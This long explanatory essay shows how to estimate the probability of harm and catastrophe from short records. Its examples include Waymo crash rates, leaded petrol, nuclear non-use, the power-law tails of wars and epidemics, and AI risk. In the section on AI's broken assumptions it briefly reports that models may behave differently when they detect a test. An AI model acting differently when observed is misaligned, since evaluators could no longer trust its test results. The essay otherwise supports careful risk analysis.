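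Case reports are weakest as evidence when the harm is already common. WHO estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. Among 100 million chatbot users at average risk, about 9,000 would therefore die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised or lowered that risk by 5%, there would be about 450 more or fewer deaths a year. Newspapers would report tragic cases either way, since a family may find a disturbing conversation on a dead relative's phone, but they seldom report cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide.

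To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow large groups of users and non-users, as epidemiologists did with smokers. They would need usage data that the companies hold, and they would have to allow for the likelihood that unhappy people turn to chatbots more often, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they were not. Until somebody does this, a sensible harm record would include two figures: deaths in which AI played some part, and deaths that would probably not have happened without it. Nobody can yet estimate the second figure for chatbots with any confidence, and it could be higher or lower than the number of cases in the news.

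### Dividing harm by exposure

A harm total also has to be divided by exposure, the amount of activity over which the harm occurred, because a widely used technology can do more harm overall than a rarely used one while being safer to use.

Electricity is the standard example. Hannah Ritchie, of the research publication Our World in Data, counted 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from the 2011 Fukushima accident, where the evacuation caused nearly all the deaths. She divided the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of nuclear electricity the world produced between 1965 and 2021 and got 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour. For coal, she used Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson's 2007 estimate of about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, which was based on European power stations and is roughly 800 times the nuclear rate.

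Most of the deaths in that coal figure come from air pollution, which kills people one at a time and far from the power station. The assumed death toll from Chernobyl affects the size of the gap between coal and nuclear, but not their order. Replacing the 433 deaths with 60,000, the top of the Greens' range, raises the nuclear figure to about 0.64, and coal is still nearly 40 times as deadly. These rates cover accidents and pollution up to 2021. They leave out any contribution that civilian nuclear programmes make to the spread of nuclear weapons, which is a large part of what worries some opponents of nuclear power.

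Driverless cars are the one field in which AI has a comparable record, because Waymo publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American urban areas. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
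| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, regardless of fault, compared with about 1,023 expected at human drivers' crash rate. They had three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected.

Waymo's raw crash count looks high, at 797 over six months in the federal records cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). But by Infobae's definition, a crash is any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, and human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, reviewed each report from 2021 to 2024. They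 judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged. On that basis, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%.

The size of Waymo's advantage varies by method and place. The IIHS researchers found that its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Waymo's human benchmark for injuries includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage 74%. A peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles, described in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected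 serious injuries. That study uses the same methods as the company's current figures, so the insurers' work is the more useful check.

Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when they mix units. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An analyst who compares Waymo's crashed vehicles with human drivers' crashes makes the driverless cars look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

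Infobae reports that critics also object to comparing new cars with costly sensors to a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, since part of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. This objection is fair if the question is whether software drives better than an alert person in an equally modern car. For a harm record, however, it is more relevant how Waymo's cars compare with the traffic they join, which is the comparison Waymo makes.

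Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in too few deaths to compare with human drivers. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving would lead to roughly three over the 271 million miles Waymo has covered. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Other driverless car companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Most other uses of AI have no agreed unit of exposure. Hours of conversation might suit chatbots, but would make no sense for a targeting system or a program that screens job applicants.

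### How long proof of harm has taken

Harm records also lag behind the harm. The dates below are rough, since both "wide use" and "proof" are matters of degree.

| Product | Wide use from | Evidence that established the harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1880s | 1930: lung scarring in factory workers; 1960: mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs | About 50 and 80 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1930s | 1979: lower intelligence scores in children with more lead in their teeth | About 45 years |
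| Cigarettes | 1910s | 1950: British and American studies of lung cancer patients | About 40 years |
| CFCs (refrigerants and spray propellants) | 1950s | 1985–1987: the Antarctic ozone hole and its chemical cause | About 35 years |

The reasons for the delay differ. Asbestos and cigarettes cause cancers that take decades to develop. Lead lowered the intelligence scores of a great many children by a few points, a loss too small for a doctor to see in a single patient. CFCs damaged the upper atmosphere, where few people were taking measurements. Manufacturers of several of these products also disputed the evidence, which lengthened the delay.

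Leaded petrol shows how a short record can mislead careful people. It went on sale in 1923, and after several workers who made the additive died, the US Surgeon General appointed a committee. Its members examined about 250 garage workers and drivers, found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the petrol, and reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. They cautioned that longer use might reveal diseases that develop more slowly, and recommended further research. A century later, lead from all sources ranks tenth among the risk factors in the Global Burden of Disease study, and the study's researchers are still revising their estimates of its harm.

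Even mature records grow as research advances. In the latest round, the same researchers added 50 pairs of risks and outcomes, including particulate pollution and dementia, so the documented harm from air pollution can rise even when pollution does not. Early action can also keep recorded harm low. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, before the extra ultraviolet light could cause skin cancer on a vast scale, so the modest death toll from CFCs is a poor guide to how dangerous they would have become.

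ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so mass use of AI chatbots is four years old. Judging by the delays in the table, it would be early to expect proof of any slow effect on mental health or children's learning. The delay may be shorter this time, because companies log conversations and researchers have far better data than in the 1920s. But AI changes much faster than lead did, so a study that follows users for ten years will produce good evidence about a chatbot that is no longer in use.

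### What a short, clean record can show

A short record can rule out harm that is frequent, quick and visible. Waymo's figures are good evidence about ordinary city crashes because the harm is immediate, people report it, and the cars have driven enough miles that hundreds of injuries would have occurred at human drivers' injury rate. AI's wider record likewise makes it very unlikely that AI already kills people on the scale of smoking, at least in ways that doctors or police would recognise.

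The same record is much weaker evidence about conditions it does not include. Waymo's cities get almost no snow. Its roughly 4,000 cars could also fail together after a faulty software update, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. An event expected once in a billion miles might easily not have happened yet. In general, a period without disasters only puts an upper limit on their frequency.

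The hardest question for AI as a whole is whether past systems resemble future ones. A low death toll from chatbots is only slight evidence about far more capable systems, though it counts against predictions of mass casualties by now. Sceptics can also fairly reply that a missing record is no evidence of danger, so the case for ranking AI above smoking must rest on other evidence. A short, clean record can precede either great harm or none that research can detect. The atomic bomb had killed no one in war before 6 August 1945, while mobile phones had a clean record in the 1990s and three decades of research have since found no convincing link to brain cancer.

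## Turning a record into a yearly probability, even when nothing has happened

When a hazard has caused no recorded harm, how high its risk could still be depends mainly on the length of the record. Statisticians have simple rules for calculating this, which are easier to follow after an example of a hazard that happens often enough to count.

### When there are events to count

The basic estimate is the number of events divided by the exposure. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, starts from 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

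If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. For x events over an exposure of n, an approximate 95% interval for the rate is

(x ± 1.96√x) / n.

The margin for the road deaths is about 355 either way, or 1%. It should be slightly wider, since several people can die in one crash.

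The rate is much less certain for rarer events. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses the example of Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. After the 1906 earthquake, Chile had 13 more by mid-2022, or 0.11 a year. The approximation is poor for fewer than about 30 events, but an exact Poisson calculation gives a range of 0.06 to 0.19 a year, a threefold uncertainty despite more than a century of good data.

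### Three rules for a record of zero

When no events have occurred, the formula gives a rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, which is not credible. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem and have several ways to handle it.

If an event hasn't happened in n years, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3/n on its yearly probability, p, when n is large. The limit is the value of p at which the chance of n quiet years in a row, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than this limit, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time, but that doesn't mean p is 95% likely to be below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication.

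Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives an average instead of a limit. It starts from a prior in which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each value's weight then shrinks by a factor of (1 − p)^n after n quiet years, and the new average is

∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. Both priors act like an imaginary earlier record of *a* events in *a* + *b* trials, so the estimate after *n* trials without an event is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Laplace's rule sets *a* and *b* to 1. The Jeffreys prior sets both to 0.5, which gives 0.5/(*n* + 1).

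Nuclear weapons make a good test case. Euronews' *Hiroshima marks 81 years since atomic bombing that ended WWII* (2026) reported on the bombing's anniversary in August 2026. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the attack on Nagasaki, three days after Hiroshima, so the years 1946 to 2025 are 80 trials without an event. Laplace's rule gives 1/82, or 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/81, or 0.6%, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.75%.

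Analysts often choose the Laplace or Jeffreys prior because it is supposed to express ignorance, so that the data determine the result. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that such priors give different estimates when nothing has happened, so the analysis cannot count as objective. Here the Laplace estimate is twice the Jeffreys estimate, even after 80 years. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters and estimated the yearly probability at about 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. The first figure is close to the Laplace estimate but only partly confirms it, because both draw on the historical record.

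### Carrying the estimate forward

It is tempting to put the 1.2% into the formula for constant yearly risks. Over the next 75 years that gives 1 − (81/82)^75, or about 60%. This would be right if we knew that the yearly chance was exactly 1.2%, but the figure is an average over many possible values. We should work out the 75-year chance for each value and then take the average, which under Laplace's prior is

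1 − 81/156 ≈ 48%.

A simpler case shows why the answer falls. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2.3%, an average of 1.2%. Over 75 years, the lower rate gives a 7% chance of nuclear use and the higher rate gives 83%. Those average 45%, well below the 60% from a fixed yearly chance of 1.2%. This is because, at the higher rate, the first use would probably come early, and the risk in later years adds nothing to the chance of at least one use.

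The 48% can also be calculated year by year. After 80 quiet years, the chance that the next year is quiet is 81/82. If it is, the record has 81 quiet years and the chance for the following year is 82/83, and so on up to 155/156. These 75 fractions multiply to 81/156, or about a 52% chance that every year is quiet. Each quiet year lowers the estimate for the next one, a decline that a constant 1.2% leaves out. With the Jeffreys prior the 75-year figure is only 28%, so the choice of prior matters more than this correction.

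### Four years of general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can attempt a very wide range of tasks, has been in mass use for four years. No event involving it has killed a million people. The same rules give these yearly figures:

| Rule | Nuclear use in war, 80 years | AI event with a million deaths, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | 1.2% | 17% |
| Jeffreys, 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.6% | 10% |
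| Exact 95% upper limit | 3.7% | 53% |

The shortcut 3/n would put the AI limit at 75%, but Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to records of more than 30 trials.

The 17% comes entirely from Laplace's prior and the four years without a disaster, so a harmless product that had been on sale for four years would get the same figure. The prior puts the chance of disaster in the first year at 50%, and four quiet years only bring it down to 17%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives this high starting point as the main reason why the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events. In 1950 the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war within the year. Laplace applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts his warning that the calculation only suited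 someone who knew nothing else about why the sun rises.

The record doesn't support a very low figure either. If the yearly chance of a million-death event were 10%, four years without one would still happen 66% of the time. If it were 0.1%, they would happen almost always. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely in 2022 should now have lowered the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 40%, even though the rates differ a hundredfold.

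The LessWrong essay proposes replacing Laplace's formula with 1/(n + M + 2), where n is the number of quiet years and M is chosen to make the first year's probability reasonable. For now, any estimate for AI depends mostly on that starting probability. If it is one in ten, M is 8 and the estimate after four quiet years is 7.1%. If it is one in 1,000, M is 998 and the estimate is still about 0.1%. The first estimate starts 100 times as high as the second, is 72 times as high after four quiet years, and would still be 12 times as high after 80.

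A good prior can help a great deal. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a dye used in X-ray imaging. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye's risk, twelve times the old risk. But if doctors had expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that it was less than five times as risky, their estimate after the 167 patients would be 0.022%, about an eightieth of that limit. AI has no such obvious predecessor. One option is to use earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and Freitas-Groff applies the Jeffreys prior to these in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*.

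Upper limits are especially misleading in a ranking. They rank AI far above nuclear weapons, at 53% to 3.7%, but they would do the same for any new product because its record is short. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule of three can be incoherent, and that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

### The starting year and the unit of time

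The nuclear count above starts in 1946. Laplace's estimate barely changes, to 1.3%, if the count starts in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had the bomb. Starting in 1992, after the Cold War, raises it to 2.8%, because a shorter record gives the prior more weight. The estimate rises even if the analyst left out the Cold War because it was unusually dangerous.

A record that starts in 1945 includes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Laplace's formula for s events in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so one year with nuclear use out of 81 gives 2/83, or 2.4%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving out the first event if the analyst chose the starting date because of it, since such a record is bound to contain an event. But the first nuclear test took place three weeks before Hiroshima, and a record that starts with the test counts the bombings as evidence. Whether they should count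 depends on how closely a world war with only one nuclear power resembles the present.

For AI the starting year matters far more. Counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, gives 70 years without the event and an estimate of 1.4%, close to the nuclear one. But for most of that time no AI program could have killed a million people, so those years provide little evidence about the risk. The LessWrong essay advises starting the count when the event becomes significantly more likely and, if that date is unclear, averaging over several possible dates.

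The unit of time can also change the answer. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because a uniform prior on the chance per decade is a different assumption from a uniform prior on the chance per year. Sevilla and Erdil's solution is a formula for continuous time, in which the chance of at least one event in the next t years, after T quiet years, is

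1 − 1/(1 + t/T).

The continuous formula gives a 50% chance of a million-death AI event in the next four years. Laplace's rule gives 33% if the past four years count as one trial, 44% if they count as four and 49% if they count as 48 monthly trials. The choice of unit matters much less for nuclear use, where the chance in the next decade is 10% counting by decades and 11% counting by years. The continuous formula avoids this arbitrary choice but still has Laplace's other fault, and Sevilla and Erdil caution against using it when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

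### Adding trials by testing

Testing can produce trials faster than waiting for years to pass. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three in reverse, dividing 3 by the rate to get the number of miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

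Self-driving cars will have some fatal crashes, which raises the number of test miles needed. Measuring their death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A test with an 80% chance of showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles if they are 20% safer, and 215 billion if they are only 5% safer. The human rate also changes, and in America it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety from fatal crashes before the cars went on sale. Waymo's cars have since driven almost 275 million miles, but they have been in fatal crashes.

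Prior knowledge can shorten or lengthen the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses the least favourable prior that fits what engineers can justify. Engineers who are 90% confident beforehand that their cars are a hundred times as safe as human drivers need 69 million miles without a death to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million.

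For chatbots, a trial can be a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined a standard set of 520 such prompts. If none of them produces harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. This is useful evidence about common harms, since it favours a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. But it favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Skilled testers can get much stronger evidence. If a method of attack works 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on safe ones, a single failed attempt gives as much reassurance as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. However, nobody can measure those percentages for a million-death event, because nobody has dangerous and safe models of the relevant kind to test.

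Every such limit also relies on assumptions about the failures that testers have not seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that without such assumptions, a limit fixed before testing would have to be 100%, because there could be a vast number of unseen kinds of failure, each of them rare.

### Which assumptions AI breaks

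The simple rules assume a constant rate, independent trials and unchanging technology. None of these assumptions is quite true, even for nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the risks of miscalculation and escalation among the nine nuclear-armed states are rising. A period without events is a poor guide to whether the risk has changed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated wars at a constant rate and found that most simulated histories contained a peace at least as long as the one after 1945. The long peace is therefore only weak evidence that large wars have become less likely.

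With AI, the rate is probably changing much faster. Suppose the danger per hour of use is constant but use doubles every year. If the first year's use is 1 unit, the first four years total 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the fifth year alone adds 16. The continuous formula would put the chance of a first disaster in that fifth year at 52%, compared with 20% if use were steady. The formula's inflated prior affects both numbers, but not the direction of the change. Growing capability also raises the risk if more capable systems can do more harm, while better safeguards lower it. Unless safeguards keep pace with use and capability, a record without disasters will make the future look safer than it is.

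Conversations with an AI model are not independent trials, because copies of one model share their flaws, just as Waymo's cars share their software. A million conversations may therefore amount to far fewer than a million independent trials, which makes the calculated upper limit too low. Shared flaws don't necessarily raise the average harm, but they concentrate it in fewer, larger events, with more years without harm in between. Kaur also notes that models can behave differently when they detect a test. A thousand harmless answers in a test might then all result from the model detecting that it was being observed.

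The technology also changes. Zhao and colleagues discuss this problem for cars, whose software is updated during testing. One defence is that a simple, separate safety system, such as one that stops the car, may stay the same while the rest changes. Chatbots have no equally simple safeguard against every kind of misuse, and companies replace their models often, so much of the four-year record describes systems that few people still use. This could bias the estimate in either direction, and it certainly reduces the number of relevant trials, which makes the prior matter even more.

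Extinction raises another difficulty, because nobody would be alive to look back on a record that included it. Beard and colleagues call this an "anthropic shadow" and observe that most risk estimates ignore it. The problem hardly affects estimates at the million-death threshold, since an event of that size would leave billions of people to record it.

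## Estimating disasters larger than any on record

Wars and epidemics have killed tens of millions of people at a time, but never billions. The zero-event rules would treat a billion-death war as having no record, which ignores useful evidence from smaller wars if small and large wars have similar causes. Another approach is to measure how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, and extend that pattern beyond the largest one on record.

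### Power laws

The sizes of wars are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events dominate the total. *Escalation dynamics* gives the scale of the difference: the median interstate war since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, and *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) puts the Second World War at 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. In the 1940s the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that war sizes follow a power law. Among wars with at least m deaths, the share with more than x deaths is then

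P(deaths > x) = (x/m)^(−a).

A smaller value of a means a heavier tail. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted this formula to the 51 wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The best fit was a = 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. (Many papers quote a + 1 instead, here 1.53.) With a = 0.53, doubling the size threshold makes wars above it only 31% rarer.

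For a billion battle deaths, the formula gives (1,000,000,000/7,061)^(−0.53), or 0.19% of such wars. There were 51 of them in 181 years, so a billion-death war would come about once in 1,900 years. Other values of a give very different answers:

| a | Average gap between wars as large as the Second World War | Average gap between wars with a billion battle deaths | Chance of a billion-death war in a century |
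|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 73 years | 360 years | 24% |
| 0.53 | 220 years | 1,900 years | 5% |
| 0.67 | 640 years | 10,000 years | 1% |
| 1.00 | 8,400 years | 500,000 years | 0.02% |

The war data are compatible with a = 0.39 and a = 0.67, which are two standard errors either side of the best fit, but not with a = 1, which is included to show the effect of a lighter tail. Raising a by d divides the estimate by (x/m)^d, so the same error in a distorts the estimate more for larger wars. Between 0.39 and 0.67, the estimates differ ninefold for a war the size of the Second World War and 28-fold for a billion deaths. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports that Clauset's own forecast has a median wait of 1,339 years for a billion-death war, with a range from under 400 years to 11,000.

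All these figures assume that large wars are as likely now as in the past. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before it became clear evidence of a change. Extrapolating to a billion battle deaths also makes no sense, because battle deaths are deaths of combatants and the world's armed forces do not contain a billion people.

### Why the average of past disasters is usually too low

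Suppose that 99 of every 100 disasters kill 1,000 people and the other one kills 10 million. The true average is about 101,000 deaths per disaster. But a record of 50 disasters has a 61% chance of containing none of the large ones, in which case its average would be 1,000.

Real wars and epidemics pose a harder version of this problem. If a is 1 or less, the power law has an infinite average, because larger events add more deaths than their rarity takes away. No real average can be infinite, since a war cannot kill more people than are alive. The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb therefore stretch the scale of deaths so that the world's population lies at infinity. If y is the death toll, L the smallest toll they include and H the world's population, the stretched toll is

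z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

For tolls far below the world's population, z is almost equal to y. Cirillo and Taleb fit a power-law tail to the stretched tolls, convert the curve back to real deaths and calculate its average, which they call the shadow mean.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 conflicts since the year 1, with deaths scaled to the world's population in 2015. Conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths killed 17.7 million people on average, while the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, did the same for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the recorded average was 13.9 million and the shadow mean was 20.1 million. These corrections are small compared with the disagreements over AI. They also depend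 on how the curve bends near the limit, which the chosen formula determines because no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people alive.

Epidemics should have heavy-tailed death tolls because outbreaks grow exponentially. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that ordinary variation in an outbreak's growth rate can produce enormous variation in its death toll. Suppose the chance that the growth rate exceeds s is e^(−bs), so that very fast growth is very rare. An outbreak that grows at rate r for a time T reaches size e^(rT), and the chance that this size exceeds x is x^(−b/T). This is a power law with tail exponent a = b/T, so the longer outbreaks grow unchecked, the heavier the tail.

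Deaths from epidemics can be compared with deaths from car accidents. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that nobody should do this, but their own method produces a finite average for epidemics, which makes the comparison possible. Their conclusion is still a fair warning against using a short record. The 1918 influenza, averaged over the years since, killed fewer people a year than road traffic does. But when the death tolls of the 72 epidemics are scaled to the world's population in 2020, they total 6.1 billion over nearly 2,450 years, or 2.5 million a year, which is twice the number of road deaths. Two outbreaks, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth, account for four fifths of that total.

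Without scaling, the average is only 144,000 deaths a year, which puts epidemics well below road traffic instead of well above it. Scaling assumes that a disease would kill the same share of people now as it did in the past, although antibiotics can now treat plague. Clauset objects to a similar adjustment for wars because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

Total deaths also don't show how quickly people died, which matters for any threshold with a time limit, such as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. Marani and colleagues (2021) measure epidemics by intensity instead, which is deaths per year as a share of the population. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the 1918 influenza killed about twice as many people as HIV/AIDS had by 2020, but about 65 times as many per year.

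The power law is open to dispute. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This distribution has a finite average and rarer extreme events than the power law. The two fitted the 21 largest epidemics about equally well, but the log-normal fitted the full range significantly better. Data simulated from a log-normal also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law.

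The estimated share of epidemics that would be extremely large depends on the curve chosen. Corral's log-normal implies that 0.3% of such epidemics would kill more than 800 million people, whereas the power law he fitted for comparison gives 1.8%. Cirillo and Taleb's fit, which uses only the larger epidemics, gives about 0.5%.

### Extending the curve to extinction

There is far more data on terrorism than on war or disease. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. For attacks with at least ten deaths, a was about 1.4. They removed the 11 September 2001 attack on New York from the data and estimated the probability of at least one attack of that size over the 40 years. A power law gave 30%, and two other curves that fitted about equally well gave 19% and 11%. This threefold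 disagreement is fairly small, given that the New York attack killed more than five times as many people as the next largest.

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extended the power law to the death of everyone alive and got a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, but advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude, and extinction lies another seven beyond the data. A very slight downward curve in the line could lower the estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more.

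The slope, a, has also varied over the decades, between 0.5 and 2. Suppose there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the 2007 level, and 8% of them kill ten or more people. The same formula then gives a 25% chance of extinction over 50 years if a = 0.5, which is absurd as a forecast, and about one in 77 trillion if a = 2.

According to titotal, the same exercise would be even less useful for AI, because there are too few deaths to establish a trend, and any curve would probably give a very low chance of extinction and apply only to current systems.

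Some people do accept figures this small for nuclear war. One calculation puts the yearly chance of extinction at about 6 in a trillion. This is the geometric mean of an estimate of 6 in 100 trillion, from curves fitted to past wars, and one of 6 in 10 billion, from a chain of steps from a first detonation through famine to extinction. The case for a very low figure is reasonable, though limited, because even a war that killed most people would probably leave survivors on remote islands and in parts of the southern hemisphere where crops could still grow.

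The main objection to extrapolating from past disasters is that the causes of harm change at the extreme. A curve fitted mostly to wars without nuclear weapons contains no information about how soot from burning cities would affect harvests. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, whereas a war today could spread everywhere. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes Steven Pinker, a psychologist known for arguing that violence has declined, as writing that a war with a billion deaths is "not astronomically unlikely". The changes can also limit harm, since an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and isolated groups may escape it altogether.

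A very small estimate also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the figure of 6 in a trillion, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the model omits something important and that the yearly risk is really one in 100,000. The average is then one in a million, about 170,000 times the model's figure. Almost all of that average comes from the possibility of error, so making the original model more precise would hardly change it. The 10% and the one in 100,000 need their own justification, so this example doesn't show that the risk is one in a million.

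The method also affects AI's rank. The same author guesses that AI has a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies a one in a million chance of extinction each year, and the guess raises this tenfold by judgement. On these figures, AI is 1.7 million times as dangerous as nuclear war. The gap would have been only tenfold if the estimate for nuclear war had been the unadjusted mammal figure, so the comparison reflects the two methods more than the two hazards.

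### Near misses

Including disasters that almost happened can make a record more informative. The risk analyst Gordon Woo calls this counterfactual analysis, which means examining how past events could have turned out worse. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a size that strikes the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. There is a 67% chance that a century of observation would include no strikes, and an analyst relying on such a record would underestimate the danger. But astronomers could also count the asteroids that passed close by.

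Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike by counting near passes. A circle centred on Earth with ten times its radius has 100 times its cross-sectional area, so about one in 100 of the asteroids that cross the circle should hit the planet, ignoring the pull of gravity. At a strike rate of 0.004 a year, about 40 would cross the circle in a century. From that count, astronomers could estimate the strike rate to within about 30%, even if no asteroid had ever hit Earth.

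There is no such conversion for nuclear weapons. The Lancet Commission lists 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or one every three years. If each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear use, the risk was 0.3% a year, and if each had a 10% chance, it was 3.3%. That none led to nuclear use only weakly favours the lower figure, since 21 harmless outcomes would happen 81% of the time in the first case and 11% in the second. The 95% upper limit on the risk is 13% per close call, or 4.4% a year, which is no better than the 3.7% limit from counting 80 years without nuclear use. The close calls improve the estimate only if there is evidence about how close each one came to nuclear use.

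People disagree about how close some near misses came to disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. Some people think this shows that the world depended on one man's good sense. Others think a safeguard worked, because the Soviet Union had assigned a person to check the system's warnings, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

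The estimate depends heavily on whether the remaining safeguards were independent. If three people each have a 90% chance of recognising a false alarm, and they judge independently, all three will be fooled one time in 1,000. If they all rely on the same faulty data during the same crisis, the figure could be close to one in ten. A string of harmless alarms is weak evidence of which case applies, because alarms usually end peacefully in both.

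The count of close calls has problems too. Governments keep some close calls secret, so a rise in the count may only mean that governments have disclosed more of them. Close calls also lead to new safety measures. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, so the crisis is imperfect evidence about the risk today. Analysts' choice of evidence also distorts estimates. Beard and colleagues note that Martin Hellman, who estimated nuclear risk from crises like the Cuban one, openly selected evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

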